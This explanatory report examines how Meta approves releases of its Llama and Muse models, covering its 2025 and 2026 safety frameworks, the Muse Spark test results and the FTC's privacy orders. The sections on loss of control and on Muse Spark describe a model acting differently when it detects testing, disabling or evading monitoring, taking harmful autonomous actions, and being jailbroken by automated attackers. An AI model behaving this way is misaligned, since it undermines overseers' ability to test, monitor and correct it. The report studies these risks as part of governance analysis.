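The paper's conclusion links the release to the "positive outcomes" of its safety analyses. The tests are therefore part of Meta's public case for releasing Llama 3.1, which is more than the Llama 1 paper offered. The paper does not state which result would have stopped the release, or who judged the results good enough. Its acknowledgements thank Zuckerberg, Cox, Al-Dahle, LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, for their support, but this is a courtesy to senior staff and does not show that they approved the release.

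The contributor lists also partly show where people went after the Responsible AI team broke up. Arcaute is listed as a contributor, which means he worked on Llama 3 for at least a fifth of the project. Chloé Bakalar, lead author of Facebook's 2021 fairness paper, is named in the acknowledgements. Neither entry describes the person's work, but both are consistent with Meta's statement that people with this expertise would continue to support its AI work from other teams.

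### Llama 4 and its thinner documentation

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. The generative AI organisation under Al-Dahle developed them. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an outside compilation of public information, reports that Meta also previewed Behemoth, a larger model used to help train the other two. Llama 4 was the first Llama generation released after Meta published a safety framework that included steps for approving a release.

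Llama 4's main safety document was its model card. The card disclosed that the training data included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's conversations with the Meta AI assistant, according to NVIDIA's copy, *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*. It also made developers responsible for testing and tuning the models for their own uses, according to ConductAtlas' *Llama 4 Model Card*. The intended scope covered 12 languages and up to five images at a time.

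The card described recurring red-team exercises and early work with specialists. According to extracts published by ConductAtlas, it named three areas for extra attention: child safety, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. These areas cover much of what Meta had tested in Llama 3.1.

Meta also provided Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which developers can use to detect harmful inputs or outputs. According to *Llama 4 Series Vulnerability Assessment*, by the security company Protect AI, Meta had built an automated attacker called GOAT (Generative Offensive Agent Testing), which imitates a hostile user and so reduces the need for human testers.

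Meta released Llama 4 without a research paper like those for the first three generations. For Llama 3.1, outsiders could read how long the weapons exercise lasted, what tools the teams had and how specialists scored their plans, and could criticise the design. Meta published no comparable account for Llama 4. The model card showed which risks the company had considered, but gave outsiders much less with which to judge how well it had tested them. Meta may still have run better tests than in 2024 and written less about them.

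Less than two months later, Meta moved Llama to the new AGI Foundations unit. In the memo seen by Axios, Cox put Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel jointly in charge of that unit and Connor Hayes in charge of AI products. One of FAIR's multimedia teams also moved to AGI Foundations. No executives left as part of the change, and Meta cut no jobs.

Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organisation "more ownership" and make it less dependent on other teams. Meta was competing with OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies, and had been losing researchers to rivals such as the French developer Mistral. Smaller teams might well build products faster. The effect on safety testing would depend on whether the testers reported to the people responsible for finishing Llama. The published account of the memo does not cover the testers or who could approve releases. The change moved development into a smaller unit,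 but Al-Dahle remained jointly responsible for the models.

### Zuckerberg and the other decision-makers

Meta finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because it performed poorly in internal tests. In the summer of 2025, members of the new Superintelligence Labs discussed abandoning it and developing a closed model instead, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, which cites The New York Times. Any such change would have needed Zuckerberg's approval. A spokesperson said that Meta's position on open models had not changed and that it had never released everything it developed.

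Together with LeCun's account of Llama 2, this is fairly good evidence that Zuckerberg decided whether Meta's leading models would be open. It is weaker evidence that he personally approved every release, since a chief executive can set the general policy and leave others to decide whether a particular model has passed its tests.

The other executives' roles are less clearly documented. Cox oversaw the product group that built Llama 2 and later divided up the teams. Al-Dahle led development and took part in the debate over openness. Pineau was an early reviewer of the Llama 2 paper, a role concerned with the quality of the publication. The legal and policy teams warned against open release in early 2023, and the Llama 2 paper thanks 14 people from legal, policy, privacy and communications for helping to guide the release that July. These teams could clearly raise objections with Zuckerberg,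 but no public document shows that they had a veto, and his decisions on openness went against their warnings.

Copyright lawsuits over Llama have added sworn testimony about the use of training data, which is a separate decision from approving the finished model. In January 2025, authors suing Meta alleged that Zuckerberg had approved training on a dataset of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025). The dataset came from LibGen, an online library of millions of pirated works. In a later case, Meta's *Administrative Motion to Quash Apex Deposition* (2026) cites his testimony from December 2024 that he had not heard of LibGen. Meta was trying to prevent lawyers from questioning him again, but a federal judge ordered him to testify, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright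 Cases* in August 2026. His further testimony could still reveal more about how decisions on Llama reached him.

The table gives the position for each release. "Not disclosed" means that the public documents and reports discussed here do not supply the answer.

| Release | Who built it | Who ran the safety tests | What Meta published about the tests | Who is on record as approving release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
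| Llama 1, February 2023 | FAIR | The researchers who built it | Benchmark scores for toxicity, bias and truthfulness; no red teaming | Zuckerberg made the decision on openness, according to The New York Times; approval of the model itself not disclosed |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | GenAI product group | More than 350 employees, contractors and vendors | Red-team method and some scores; no details of the weapons tests | Zuckerberg, according to LeCun |
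| Llama 3 and 3.1, April and July 2024 | Llama Team in Meta's AI organisation | Internal red team with outside experts; team size not disclosed | Detailed paper on Llama 3.1, including cyber, chemical and biological uplift studies; size of the weapons study not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Generative AI organisation, which Meta split in May 2025 | Red teams working with specialists; team size not disclosed | Model card naming the main risk areas; no research paper at release | Not disclosed |

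## How Meta's 2025 and 2026 frameworks assign the release decision

Meta has not disclosed who approved Llama 3 or Llama 4, but since February 2025 it has published rules for such decisions. Under the *Frontier AI Framework*, an unnamed "leadership team" approved releases. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which assigns the decision to the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta also changed how it determines that a model is dangerous and what it does in response. Muse Spark, the first model released under the new rules, is the best public example of how Meta applies them.

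### Anticipate, evaluate and mitigate, decide

Meta divides the 2026 procedure into three stages, much as it did in 2025. In the anticipate stage, staff begin with the plan for a model, which covers its expected abilities, intended uses, computing needs and form of release. The release can range from use by Meta's own employees to publication of the weights. Staff compare the plan with existing models, including other companies', and choose a reference class, a group of similar models that indicates which risks and tests to expect.

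They also hold workshops with experts, sometimes from outside Meta, to work out threat scenarios, which are specific routes to a catastrophe. In one scenario, a small group with little skill uses AI to master complex chemical or biological procedures. In another, an AI system finds and exploits software flaws that a team of experts would need a month or more to find. This stage produces a reference class, a list of scenarios and a test for any new scenario the workshops identify. Meta does not name anyone who must approve these, though a central review process can bring findings to senior decision-makers at any point.

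In the evaluate and mitigate stage, testers measure how far the model could help carry out the scenarios. They usually work on a version without safeguards, and use automated benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies. The set of tests isn't fixed, so a model that becomes good at coding, for instance, is typically then tested on its ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk use the results to assign a risk level: moderate or lower, high, or critical. The level determines which safeguards and security measures the model needs before Meta can consider deploying it. Engineers then add the safeguards, and testers try to defeat them.

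In 2026, Meta began withholding some of the tests behind the ratings from the teams that train the model, so those teams cannot tune it to pass them. This keeps training and testing somewhat separate even when both groups work in the same division.

In the decide stage, staff estimate the residual risk, usually by going back through the threat scenarios with the safeguards in place. The relevant research or product teams review the estimate, joined by reviewers from several disciplines "as needed" (the 2025 wording). The decision-makers can then ask for more tests or information, require more safeguards, or approve the model. Outright refusal is not a listed option, though they could send a model back for more work indefinitely. Under both versions, the people who built the model or wanted to use it could in principle be the only ones who review it before the final decision.

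The choice between open and closed weights is part of the plan at the start of this procedure, and neither framework identifies who makes it. Zuckerberg made that choice for Llama 2, according to LeCun. Neither framework prevents him from making it again or from holding back a model that has passed its review.

### What each risk level means

The table compares the risk levels in the two versions.

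| Risk level | Test in 2025 | Consequence in 2025 | Test in 2026 | Consequence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | "Stop development"; only a small number of experts keep access | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned deployment | "Develop with Mitigations"; development continues only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and deployment only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
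| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable it | "Do not release"; staff add safeguards to reduce the risk to moderate | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy with mitigations", if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Moderate ("moderate or lower" in 2026) | The model gives no significant uplift | "Release" | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a scenario | "Deploy" |

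Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model reached the critical level only if it uniquely enabled a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. A model that cut the time a group needed to plan a biological attack from two years to six months would not have been critical if the group could have managed without it. Under the 2026 framework, a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, which is much easier to establish.

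In the change log attached to the 2026 framework, Meta describes "substantially contribute" as replacing "uniquely enable" at both the high and critical levels. That is not quite accurate. The test for the high level changed less, because it already depended on significant uplift in 2025. The critical level changed more, because it now also covers harm during development, before any release. In the chemical and biological domain, this includes theft of the weights, misuse inside the company, and a model acting on its own.

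Two less prominent edits also widen what counts as dangerous. The 2025 cyberattack scenario involved a fully patched network with the best available defences, while the 2026 scenario requires only defences typical of that kind of target. Both frameworks cover only outcomes that people cannot already bring about with existing tools, but the 2026 version excludes general-purpose AI from those tools. Under the old wording, staff could have argued that Meta's model added nothing because a rival's model already made an attack possible. That argument is now harder to make, although Meta still defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who may use existing AI models.

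The consequences of a risk rating became softer in 2026. For high-risk models, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The difference is smaller than the wording suggests, because under both versions staff can add safeguards to a high-risk model and release it once the risk falls to moderate. However, the default changed from refusing release to deploying with conditions.

Meta's retreat at the critical level is more substantial. In 2025 it committed to pausing development as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a scenario, and to investigating whether there were other obstacles to the catastrophe. If there were none, development would stay paused until staff found adequate safeguards. If staff did find other obstacles, they could add these to the framework as new scenarios, test the model again and lower its risk level to high.

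The 2026 framework contains no promise to stop development and no automatic pause during an investigation. However, the text below the risk table allows further development of a critical model only if the risk assessments are complete and tested safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower. A model that failed this strict condition would have to wait. The table itself has only the looser phrase "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define there. Staff could therefore cite the table to justify continuing or the text below it to justify stopping.

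The 2026 rules also apply to more models. The 2025 glossary defined frontier AI as models that exceed the most advanced ones in existence, although the opening section also included models that match them. A developer behind its competitors could have used the glossary definition to exempt its own models. No public document shows how Meta applied the 2025 procedure to Llama 4. The 2026 definition covers a model if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's own existing models in any of the catastrophic domains, or if Meta used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.

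### Loss of control and numerical limits

The 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In 2026 Meta added loss of control, which it defines as people being unable to steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have a significant effect on the world, with no practical way to regain that power. Meta assesses whether two means of control, testing a model before deployment and monitoring it afterwards, would fail, rather than trying to list every disaster that might follow.

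Testing could fail if AI sped up AI research so much that new abilities appeared faster than staff could check them. It could also fail if a model recognised when it was being tested and behaved differently. Monitoring could fail if a model disabled the monitoring software or learned to avoid detection.

Meta assesses these dangers in two rounds. Testers begin with fairly simple tasks, such as software jobs that would take a human professional two hours or more, or a hidden side task that the model must complete while doing its main work. Models that cannot do these tasks are rated moderate or lower, and the rest go on to harder tests, including research work typical of a senior engineer at Meta. If a model does well on those, Meta analyzes it further to decide whether it is high-risk or critical.

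In 2025, Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was too immature for fixed numerical limits. The 2026 framework has several, most of them offered as examples:

- **Cyberattacks:** a model stays at moderate or lower if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that does better counts provisionally as high-risk, and Meta will not deploy it until it has completed more realistic tests.
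- **Biological weapons:** on a benchmark called BioTIER, the system should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when attackers use a typical set of tricks to get round its refusals.
- **Loss of control:** once a model has reached certain abilities, it should score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour.

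Numerical limits make adherence easier to check, because an outsider can compare a published score with a published limit. But some of these limits are lenient. A system could meet the 40% figure and still give dangerous answers to more than half of the disguised requests. Meta can also revise the examples as its tests develop.

### Who can approve a release

Meta's 2026 framework is inconsistent about whether the Director of Alignment and Risk can give final approval for a model's deployment without the Chief AI Officer. Under section 2.1.3, either of them can approve deployment, but section 2.3 requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, after consultation with the relevant teams.

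The most sensible way to reconcile them is to assume that either officer can delay a release by demanding more tests or safeguards, but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. This fits the chain of command, since the Chief AI Officer supervises the Director. However, Meta sets out no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and the Chief AI Officer could presumably overrule the Director's objection. The same problem arises earlier, when they assign the risk level together.

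Naming the posts is still an improvement, because outsiders could not tell who was responsible under the 2025 framework. Its "leadership team" could have been any group of senior staff, with different members for each model. A footnote referred only to "senior-level decision-makers" who approved the final judgement of uplift.

*Life After Llama*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Alexandr Wang became chief AI officer in June 2025, when Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, the company he co-founded. He also runs model development. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, describes him as the leader of TBD Lab, the unit at the centre of Zuckerberg's AI strategy. Wang is therefore responsible for building the Muse models that need his approval.

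This arrangement lets Wang tell engineers to fix a fault or give testers more computing power without first persuading another department, and he knows the models well. But he has strong reasons to want a release on time, and the Director, who is best placed to object, works for him. The framework requires him to give the Director enough staff, money and computing power to do the job, but he decides how to allocate them. Meta's board oversees product and regulatory compliance, and an internal governance team periodically reviews risk management, but neither has to approve a release.

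It is not publicly clear who has held the Director's post. The most likely candidate is Summer Yue, the contact for Meta's report on Muse Spark. IQ.wiki's *Summer Yue*, an online encyclopedia entry and so fairly weak evidence, describes her as a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) and a former director of safety and standards at Scale AI. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* refers to MSL's "director of safety and alignment". These titles are similar to the one in the framework but do not match it. If Yue did hold the post, both officers came from Scale AI. By July 2026 the contact for Meta's newest report was Nathaniel Li, but this does not establish that the Director had changed.

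In June 2026 Meta hired staff from Virtue AI, a safety and security start-up that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. Four months later it let them go, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed this to clashing work styles and said that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. Meta had evidently wanted more expertise of this kind and failed to keep it, though this is not evidence that the Director lacks resources.

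### The Muse Spark decision

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 as the closed model behind its Meta AI assistant. On the same day it published the new framework, which it presented together with the model's safety report in a post, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The full report, *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, is dated 28 April, twenty days after the launch. The framework requires Meta to publish such reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" but sets no deadline, so the delay does not clearly break the rule.

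Before launching Muse Spark, Meta gave early versions to a small percentage of users, after a preliminary risk assessment and with chemical and biological safeguards switched on. Meta writes that this followed its new framework, which has provisions for such trials. But Meta did not publish the framework until launch day, so staff must have been working from an unpublished version.

#### Ratings before and after safeguards

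The chemical and biological tests produced the most serious result. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on the same test, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a later version of Muse Spark. Testers also examined the practical obstacles to acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. Muse Spark scored 92% on the operational side, 66.7% on chemical threats and 50% on biological threats.

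Meta concluded that it could not rule out the model contributing substantially to a threat scenario, and rated the model high-risk before safeguards. This was a cautious reading, because an unnamed open-weight model that Meta tested for comparison had done about as well on the practical obstacles. A reviewer who cared only about marginal risk might have argued for a lower rating on that basis.

Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems that detect persistent misuse and monitor users' behaviour over time. The deployed assistant refused 98% of the requests on BioTIER, well above the framework's 80%, and 99.4% of those on a test about chemical agents. Meta judged the residual risk to be moderate or lower, which permitted release. It did not publish the full list of safeguards, saying this would help people defeat them. Outsiders can therefore check the refusal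 scores but not how well the monitoring works.

The rating applies only to Muse Spark as Meta deployed it. The testers did not consider attackers who retrain the model, since users had no access to the weights. They also postponed a full assessment of whether the model could help well-resourced groups develop new kinds of biological weapon, although Meta thought it might pose similar risks there. Another test, which was not limited to weapons, used the model without the assistant's extra filters. Automated attackers that adapted their approach over a conversation obtained prohibited content in 44.6% of cases, compared with 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

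Muse Spark was less capable at hacking. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a standard benchmark, on its first attempt, but none of the ten scenarios in a more demanding simulation. Meta rated its cyber risk moderate or lower even without safeguards.

Meta gave the same rating for loss of control, although the model took harmful actions 47.7% of the time in simulated situations where it could act by itself. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. The framework's 50% limit appears to apply to this test. Meta published that limit on the day it launched the model and had presumably seen the score by then, so meeting the limit is not much reassurance.

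The other result came from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems for deception, which found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had observed before. Meta then found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities or the launch decision. It also found that Muse Spark voiced suspicion of a test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks but only 2% from internal ones. This supports Meta's view that its main safety tests were sound. But Meta conceded that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out.

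#### Sign-off and the position of the testers

The report names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk level. They consulted the Legal, Policy, Risk and Compliance teams regularly during development and testing. According to Meta, the process ended with agreement on the scope of deployment, confirmation that the safeguards met legal and policy requirements, and sign-off on the risk ratings.

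This is far more than Meta disclosed about approval for any Llama model, but it still leaves a gap where the framework is ambiguous. The sign-off Meta describes covers the risk ratings, and the report's account of governance does not specify which officer approved the deployment. It also does not say whether any of the four consulted teams objected, or whether an objection could have stopped the launch.

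The people who tested Muse Spark were not independent of the people who built it. MSL developed the model, and MSL's own preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team wrote the report with an AI security team. Outside groups also tested the model. Apollo Research tested its alignment, the security company Gray Swan tested its resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and an external red team found a handful of ways to get round its refusals, most of which Meta fixed before launch.

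The testers also published unfavorable findings about the model, which suggests they had some freedom to report problems. But Wang led the model's development and had the final say on its risk level, and Meta describes no approval by anyone outside his chain of command.

### Later Muse models

On 3 June 2026, Meta published its report on Muse Spark Contemplating, a version of Muse Spark that uses several AI agents to reason for longer. Meta repeated only the tests it expected longer reasoning to affect, and kept the earlier risk ratings. It did not rerun the practical hacking tests. It assumed the results would match Muse Spark's, because users could reach the new version only through a chat window, without the tools an attack would require. The report again refers to both officers and the four consulted teams.

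Muse Spark 1.1 was a bigger change, since outside developers could now build their own agents with the model. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta released it on 9 July. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) carries the same date, so there was no delay this time. The model solved 92.9% of the Cybench challenges, up from 65.4%. Before safeguards, Meta could no longer rule out a high risk of cyberattacks, and the chemical and biological rating remained high. After adding safeguards for outside developers, Meta put the residual risk in both domains at moderate or lower. The rate of harmful actions in the test of misaligned behaviour fell from 47.7% to 1.1%.

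Meta disclosed less about the decision itself. Under the framework, preparedness reports should detail the internal processes behind a recommendation to deploy a model. The governance section of the 1.1 report is a single paragraph that mentions "oversight and decision-making processes" but does not name either officer or any of the teams they consulted. It gives little of the required detail, even though this was the first Muse model for which Meta could not rule out a high rating in two domains.

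In August 2026 Meta returned to open weights by releasing Muse Glimmer, a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta also planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. Meta had launched that model only days earlier without releasing its weights.

Opening the weights would require a different safety case because testers would have to consider malicious retraining, which Meta left out of its reports on Muse Spark and Contemplating. The framework also requires Meta to update a model's preparedness report if a change materially alters the model's risk assessment, and gives a move from closed to open release as an example. If Muse Spark 1.2 is at least as capable in biology as its predecessors, Meta could not rely on monitoring users after an open release. It would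 need safeguards that survive retraining, or evidence that the model is less dangerous than its predecessors.

Zuckerberg argued for openness in a 14-page letter accompanying the August announcement. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta also announced a new independent board governance structure for model releases. The April framework gives no such body a role. The new structure would give someone outside the Chief AI Officer's line of command real release authority for the first time if it can block releases, but not if it can only advise on them.

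On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two more models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, and described them as the company's most capable so far. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) covered their protections the next day. It is unclear whether Meta also published a full preparedness report for them, or who approved their release. An outline of safeguards alone would not meet the framework's requirements for such a report.

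## How people reviewed product risks before 2025

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order requires Meta's privacy review, but not its release frameworks. Until 2025, teams of specialists made most of the judgements in these reviews, with some help from software.

### The orders of 2012 and 2020

The FTC's first privacy case against Facebook ended in a settlement in 2012. The agency had accused the company of telling users they could limit who saw their information while still sharing it with outside developers. The settlement barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy protections and required it to run a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, from a later stage of the same case, recounts this history.

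The accounting firm PwC reported to Facebook in June 2019 that it could not complete its assessment of the programme, but that it would have found the privacy controls too ineffective to give reasonable assurance, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

By then the FTC was investigating whether Facebook had broken the 2012 order. Protti recalled in *Final FTC Agreement Represents a New Level of Accountability for Privacy* that the investigation had begun after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. In July 2019 the Department of Justice sued on the agency's behalf, alleging that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data, had failed to maintain an adequate privacy programme, and had used phone numbers for advertising after collecting them for account security.

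Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order, without admitting most of the allegations. Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement on 23 April 2020. The FTC issued the order four days later, with two commissioners dissenting. The order lasts at least 20 years.

### What a privacy review must contain

Part VII of the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) requires the company to review every new or modified product, service or practice that involves users' information before putting it into effect. The company must assess the risks to that information and the safeguards against them. It must also consider whether users receive enough notice and, if necessary, give consent. It then records the safeguards and whether it approved the change, approved it with conditions, or rejected it.

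Changes that present a material risk need a fuller written report, called a Privacy Review Statement. The order gives these examples:

- a completely new product, service or practice that has never had a privacy review;
- a material change in how the company collects, uses or shares information, including with other companies it owns;
- a product, service or practice directed at minors;
- one that involves health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information.

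The statement describes what information the product will collect and how the company will use, keep and share it. It also covers notice and consent, the risks, and the safeguards. If the company knew of other safeguards and did not adopt them, it must list them and give its reasons. This requirement lets an outside assessor see whether the company considered a safer design and why it chose another.

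Every quarter, the company's compliance officers send the chief executive and the independent assessor a report containing a summary, all the Privacy Review Statements and a list of every privacy decision. The FTC can request a copy. The compliance officers and the chief executive, named in the order as Mark Zuckerberg, must also certify to the FTC each quarter that the programme complies with the order in all material respects. Zuckerberg can rely on the summaries, his own knowledge and his staff's certifications, so he does not have to read the individual statements.

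The order does not require a human to carry out privacy reviews. The phrase "manual reviews" appears only in a passage about monitoring outside app developers. Named officers must sign the certifications, but Part VII lets the company decide who or what assesses each product. It also requires the company to adjust its programme in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods". Meta could therefore automate reviews without breaking the order, as long as they still assessed the risks properly and the programme still protected users' information.

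The order also lets Meta launch products without the FTC's permission, but Meta must have safeguards for the material risks it identifies.

All these duties concern what the order calls Covered Information, meaning information from or about an individual consumer, such as names, locations, photos, phone numbers and private posts. If Meta plans to train a model on Instagram posts, privacy review covers the use of those posts. But the order does not require Meta to test the finished model for dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

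### The board committee and the independent assessor

Under the order, a committee of independent directors must oversee the privacy programme. It meets at least four times a year, and management must brief it each quarter on compliance and on any material risks. The company cannot remove its chief privacy officer for product unless a majority of the committee agrees. The Director of Alignment and Risk, who helps decide on model releases, has no known equivalent protection.

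Meta has since widened the committee's work, and under the *Privacy & Product Compliance Committee Charter* (2024) its members also oversaw compliance in content integrity, young people's well-being and AI development. This gave directors a supervisory role in AI, but it does not show that they approved any Llama release. Meta's *Charter of the Audit & Privacy Committee* (2025) assigns oversight of the privacy programme to a committee that also supervises the company's accounts and audits. The FTC's order allows Meta to give the privacy role to an existing committee.

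The company must also pay for an outside assessor under the 2020 order. It first chose the consulting firm Protiviti, and FTC staff and the Department of Justice approved the choice. The assessor reports on the programme's first 180 days and then on each two-year period. It must look for gaps and weaknesses, and it cannot rely mainly on what managers tell it. It examines documents, tests samples and interviews staff, and meets the board committee each quarter, partly without management present.

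This gives the assessor much of the procedural and operational information that Homewood and colleagues say a reviewer of a safety framework would want. The FTC gets the full assessments, but the public sees only redacted versions. If the reporting periods have stayed on schedule, the current one runs from April 2025 to April 2027 and covers much of Meta's move to automated decisions.

### How staff reviewed a product

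An earlier version of Meta's privacy progress update, which covers 2024, says that a team of privacy experts from different departments assessed a project and decided what had to change before launch. An undated Meta job advertisement, *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, adds that a programme manager ran the reviews of AI products and had to lead the product manager and staff from legal, public policy, marketing and security to a consensus on how to reduce the risks.

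The reviewers worked from eight internal expectations. For example, a product should collect only the data it needs, keep it only as long as necessary, and use it for a limited and clearly stated purpose. Another expectation was fairness, including attention to risks for vulnerable people.

If the team could not agree on a risk or a remedy, it had to take the dispute to product and policy leaders, and ultimately to the chief executive. Zuckerberg reportedly had the final say on releasing Llama 2 as well, but for privacy disputes Meta had put this in a written rule.

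After the decision, Meta ran a technical check that engineers had built the agreed protections. It had partly automated this step and connected it to its software development tools. A review of the plan alone could miss a coding error like the one in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13. Facebook had promised that children could communicate only with contacts their parents had approved, but from June 2018 to July 2019, the error let some children on Android phones join group chats with unapproved contacts.

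Meta reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month, or more than 60 each working day. It reported that over 3,000 employees focused mainly on privacy but did not say how many of them conducted reviews, so the time spent on each project cannot be calculated. Meta had also begun to reuse decisions from similar past projects and to automate parts of the review.

The reviewers seem to have had the power to delay launches. Around February 2025, the financial news site TipRanks summarised a report in The Information about a Meta memo. According to the memo, privacy teams would have less authority to delay products, and Meta would re-examine some earlier decisions because certain practices had become "risk-averse". This account is second-hand, but managers would have had little reason to reduce an authority that nobody used. The account does not establish whether the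 delays protected users or wasted time.

### Integrity review

Integrity review dealt with harmful content, which a new feature can spread even when Meta handles personal data properly. For instance, a change to a recommendation system might promote false stories without collecting anything new about users. Internal documents seen by NPR list integrity alongside youth risk and AI safety as a sensitive area of product review.

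The FTC's order uses "integrity" in a different sense, to mean protecting information from unauthorised destruction, corruption or falsification. The order does not require Meta to check whether a new feature will spread harmful content, and integrity review in the United States appears to have been the company's own practice.

Integrity reviews get less outside oversight than privacy reviews. Meta does not have to send the FTC's assessor a quarterly list of integrity decisions, and the FTC's order would not prevent it from shortening or ending these reviews. The board committee's 2024 remit covered integrity, but Meta had set that part of the remit itself. Meta has also published much less about how integrity reviewers worked and who could overrule them. Some features could still need both kinds of review. A messaging feature for teenagers, for example, might need a privacy review because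 of the data it collected and an integrity review because of what people might send.

### The assessor's findings in 2021

Protiviti's first assessment covered October 2020 to April 2021. The firm found that the main foundations of an effective programme were in place and called the programme's design "logical and appropriately comprehensive". But it found gaps and weaknesses and concluded that "substantial additional work is required". MLex, a regulatory news service, obtained a redacted copy and reported that Facebook had moved too slowly in several areas.

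In its cover letter to the FTC, Facebook promised to address the remaining findings promptly. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021) described the report as the first step in a long process.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the human reviewers did their work. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes whole paragraphs missing from the list of documents that Protiviti examined. The FTC later summarised the assessor's findings on privacy review, but blacked out the details in the public version. The reviewers may have missed serious risks, or they may have made sound decisions and documented them badly. The assessment is good evidence that the new programme was incomplete, but much weaker evidence of how good individual decisions were.

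### The FTC's proposal to halt launches

In May 2023 the FTC proposed a much stricter order. It would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. An outside firm could then have held up launches across the company, which no outsider could do under the 2020 order. The FTC also wanted to stop Meta from profiting from data about users under 18 and to strengthen privacy review.

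The commissioners voted 3–0 to begin the proceeding, which the FTC described as a chance for Meta to respond before any final decision. They relied partly on Protiviti's findings and also cited the errors in Messenger Kids and Facebook's failure to cut off some outside apps' access to users' data after 90 days of inactivity, which it had promised to do. Both problems ended before October 2020, the deadline for the new privacy programme, so they are not evidence that privacy review under the 2020 order failed.

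In its formal response of 1 April 2024, Meta (2024) denied breaking the order. It argued that the assessor's job was to find gaps, and that some were to be expected in the first six months of a 20-year programme. Two experts supported Meta's case in accompanying reports. One, the Harvard professor Eugene Soltes, wrote that the number of gaps was not a useful measure of a programme's effectiveness.

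Meta also argued that many of the findings concerned standards it had set for itself. For example, the order requires privacy training for employees, but Meta had extended the training to interns and contingent workers and then faced criticism over how many people had completed it. Meta said it had since fixed the problems from 2021, and that the assessor's 2023 report found no gaps in the vast majority of its safeguards. It added that the FTC had not identified any harm to users.

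The improvement after 2021 is a strong argument against halting every launch based on the first assessment, though redactions weaken it by hiding many of the supporting figures. The absence of identified harm is less persuasive, because privacy review is meant to catch problems before they hurt anyone, and users often cannot find out how a company has handled their data.

The main question in the dispute has since been whether the FTC may change the settlement without Meta's consent. Judge Kelly first ruled that he no longer had jurisdiction over the agreement, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. Meta had brought a separate constitutional challenge. In that case, a district judge and then an appeals court refused in March 2024 to halt the FTC's proceeding, Fortune (2024) reported.

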